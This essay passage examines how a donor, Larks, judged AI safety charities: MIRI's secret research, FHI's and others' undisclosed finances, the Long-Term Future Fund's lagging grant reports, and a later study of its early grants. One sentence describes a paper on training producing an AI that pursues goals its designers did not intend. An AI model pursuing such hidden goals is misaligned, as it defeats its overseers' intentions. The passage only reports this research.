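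But a donor can't tell whether secret research is valuable. Larks listed less flattering explanations for the silence. The researchers might have failed to produce anything publishable, might enjoy believing that they had exciting secrets, or might be doing something bad and not want to get caught. MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed in their work, but he pointed out in 2019 that talented, reclusive teams have often spent years on something pointless. He also thought that hiding good work hurts recruitment by making the field look unproductive.

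Funding unseen work encourages charlatans, but refusing to fund it gives researchers a financial reason to reveal things they should keep quiet. The first risk matters more for a small donor, because his refusal hardly changes the incentives of a group that spends millions a year, while his whole gift is wasted if the group is producing nothing. Larks' refusal mattered somewhat more than most, since other donors read his reviews.

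### Three possible remedies

In 2018 Larks considered three ways to deal with missing disclosure. The first was for the researchers to be "impeccably deontologically moral", meaning they would follow moral rules even when breaking one seemed likely to do good. This mattered because someone who thinks the world is at stake could easily justify misleading a few donors. Larks didn't think MIRI met this standard, though he said the same of many other organisations.

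Another possibility was for large donors to read the private work and confirm it was worth supporting. Smaller donors could then rely on their approval, or MIRI could decide that it no longer needed small donors. This is roughly how an audit works, and it seems the most practical of the three options. Larks knew of no such arrangement, though he acknowledged that MIRI might be keeping one secret.

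Finally, he wondered whether donors could trust MIRI's staff to leak evidence of wrongdoing without leaking dangerous research. Such leaks might expose a fraud, but they would help much less with the more likely problem of honest people working hard on something that fails, because those people would have no wrongdoing to report.

### The refusals, and what MIRI then announced

Larks refused to fund MIRI in 2018 and again, in almost the same words, in 2019. Both times he also mentioned its large budget. He still gave MIRI credit for the research he could read, and in 2019 he called one of its papers excellent. That paper, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, described how a training process that searches for a good AI system might produce one that pursues different goals from those its designers intended.

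He also saw signs that MIRI was becoming isolated. Two academic philosophers had criticised its theory of rational decision-making. Larks thought their criticisms were mostly mistaken, but they convinced him that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood the academic work they were attacking. He suspected that secrecy had made this worse. MIRI asked him to mention that a leading philosophy journal had just accepted one of its papers on the theory, which is fair evidence that it was not completely isolated.

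In 2020 Larks wrote that MIRI seemed to have good people and a good track record, and that the little it released was strong. But he couldn't support a large organisation that had gone "without tangible evidence for many years".

Within days of that review, MIRI announced that the research it had started in 2017, much of it secret, had not made enough progress. It wound the projects down, and most of its engineers left. Larks wrote in 2021 that this didn't much change his opinion, since he had never given MIRI much credit for the secret programme.

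The announcement partly supports Larks's caution, since anybody who had funded the programme on trust had paid for work that MIRI found disappointing. But MIRI reported the failure openly, which counts against the more sinister explanations for its silence. It had also said in 2019 that progress was slower than expected, though Larks gave this little weight because he thought such statements mostly reflect how optimistic or "salesy" an organisation is.

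Ambitious research often fails, and Larks had refused to hold disappointing experiments against Ought. But he could read about those experiments, so other researchers could learn from them, whereas outsiders may learn nothing from a failed secret project except that it failed.

### Groups that did not share their accounts

MIRI hid its research but told Larks what it spent and how much it had in the bank. Other groups published their research but didn't share their finances. The AI Safety Camp asked for donations on its website in 2019, but nobody answered when Larks wrote to its contact address. The camp sent him its figures the next year and he still didn't choose it, so the missing accounts can't have been the only obstacle.

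FHI's lack of disclosure was more serious. Larks had long admired its research, but FHI didn't answer his questions about donations in 2019 or 2020. After he published the 2020 review, it told him that it couldn't share the financial information he wanted. In 2021 it said it couldn't share its finances because Oxford had banned it from fundraising. It expected the ban to end in the new year and had enough money to last until then. Larks didn't know the reason for the ban and wrote that the lack of disclosure made it very difficult to examine FHI properly.

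The ban was a sign of more serious problems at FHI, which closed in April 2024. According to its closing statement, Oxford's philosophy faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and later decided not to renew its remaining staff's contracts. A reader could not have learned this from FHI's papers, so a donor who mainly reads research should still ask about money.

Larks ended the 2021 review by complaining that some of the organisations doing the best research "simply do not provide the level of disclosure required for evaluation". He did not name them, but MIRI and FHI fit the description best. By then MIRI also had enough money to last more than five years, which could have ruled it out by itself.

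### How the fund's reporting got worse

By this standard the LTFF looked like a good choice in 2019, when its managers published long explanations of their grants. In 2020 the fund gave about 3% of the year's total to a PhD student it didn't name. The managers described the grant's purpose and brought in an extra outside reviewer, and Larks was fairly confident that it was a decent grant. But donors can't check for favouritism if they don't know who received the money. In 2021 the fund began to let people apply on the understanding that it wouldn't name them.

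Larks was more worried by what looked like carelessness. On 20 December 2021, the latest grants on the fund's website were from April, although the fund had made two more rounds of grants since then. The total it described as paid out "to date" was about eight months old and omitted 55 grants worth about $3.5 million. Larks counted about $4.96 million in grants that year, so the website left out roughly 70% of the money granted. It also didn't mention the part-time managers who had helped during the year, one of whom had asked Larks not to name them.

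Larks had excused earlier mistakes because volunteers ran the fund. By 2021 the managers could be paid and had promised better disclosure, so he expected an improvement, but he concluded that donors had much less accurate information than in previous years. He also regretted that an outside check had weakened. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that set up the fund, used to approve every grant, but he understood that this had become more of a formality. It had vetoed only one grant that he knew of, but people widely agreed that that grant was a bad one.

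### What he relied on instead

Larks still gave the fund his whole donation. He wrote in the conclusion that its public disclosure had been weak but that "what they've shared privately has been adequate". The managers had sent him drafts about their recent grants, which he reviewed much as he did an organisation's papers.

Larks estimated that 66% of the LTFF's money went to work relevant to AI. He also estimated that 85% went to grants he would have made himself, counting some grants in part, which left about $740,000 for things he wouldn't have funded. By comparison, he would have made about 75% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants that year. None of the LTFF's grants seemed significantly harmful to him. The largest was $572,000 for forecasting research with the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

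The 85% measures how far the managers agreed with Larks, which is a good reason for him to delegate to them but a weaker one for anybody with different tastes. It doesn't show whether the grants worked, and readers couldn't check the figure because Larks didn't publish his verdict on each grant.

His survey of other organisations' second preferences has a similar weakness. Most respondents had presumably not seen the unpublished grants either, so they were vouching for the fund's people and its earlier work. The fund had a large lead, but Larks gave no numbers, and he admitted that he should have told the organisations beforehand that he would publish only combined results. He also thought that groups friendlier with him were more likely to answer, though the lead was probably too large for this to explain all of it.

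### Sempere's study of the early grants

The best public evidence came from Nuño Sempere, who in 2021 examined the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019. By then, the recipients had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched quickly for each one on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and compared what he found with the grant's goals. He did not contact the recipients, and he left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest. He sorted the other 23 as follows.

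| Result | Grants |
|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 |
| As successful as expected | 5 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 |
| Not successful | 3 |
| Very little information | 6 |

Larks thought this was generally quite positive for the fund, and it is a respectable result for risky grants to little-known people. Of the 17 grants that Sempere could judge, 11 had met or beaten expectations. The six he could not judge had received more than a third of the money. Some of those recipients may have done useful work without posting it online, and others may have done nothing.

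The study is also a limited guide to the fund Larks chose in 2021. By then, only Oliver Habryka was still a full manager out of the four Larks had listed in 2019, and the fund's yearly grants had more than tripled since 2020. But Sempere could do the study because the fund had named its early recipients and many of them had published their work, whereas nobody outside MIRI could have done the same for its secret research.

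### Was this consistent?

Larks was consistent if the test is whether he could check the work before he donated. MIRI had been "very generous with their time" in trying to help him understand its work, but he still couldn't examine the results. The fund showed him its grants. Its missing reports were also mostly late, whereas MIRI planned to keep its results private unless it had a reason to release them.

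Readers couldn't see most of the fund's grants for 2021, so they were being asked to trust its managers much as MIRI had asked donors to trust its researchers. Larks, however, had seen the private material, which put him in the role of the large donor in his 2018 proposal. Such a donor helps other people only by vouching for what he has seen, and Larks declined to do this. He wrote that his choice "should not be considered a 'recommendation'" and was just where he was giving that year.

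The reason was Larks's conflicts of interest. In 2019 he named two funders he would not evaluate because he had conflicts with both, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2020 he disclosed that his wife had done contract work for Open Philanthropy. In 2021 he said that he had accumulated many conflicts and that a separate ethical duty kept him from disclosing them individually, so he might have a conflict with any organisation in the review.

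A commenter objected that readers learn almost nothing from a warning about everything, and suggested that Larks label each organisation as one where he had no conflict, a mild one or a stronger one. Larks agreed that this would be much more useful and said he had done essentially that in an earlier draft. But the ethical duty made it difficult even to reveal whether he had a conflict with a particular group.

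Larks's warning was honest, but it left readers with little reason to follow him. He had good grounds to give his own money to the LTFF. A reader who applied his 2018 argument about MIRI would have asked the fund's managers for the missing reports before donating.

### What changed later

In August 2023 the fund caught up with a report on its grants from January 2022 to April 2023, some of which were well over a year old by then. The report listed 327 grants worth about $12 million but explained only some of them in detail. Fifty-two recipients, who received about $1.4 million in total, had asked for anonymity. That was nearly 12% of the money, compared with the 3% that had bothered Larks in 2020.

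The fund became more open in other respects. EA Funds put its grants in a searchable public database. The LTFF also used invented applications, based on real ones, to describe the kinds of project it could support with different amounts of extra money. This gave all donors a rough version of what Larks had learned from the rejected applications the managers showed him privately.

MIRI changed more. In January 2024 it said it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. It set up a team that publishes papers on how governments could control dangerous AI. In September 2025 its two best-known figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. A donor can now read most of what MIRI produces, but much of it is public outreach, which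 Larks thought would probably do more harm than good.
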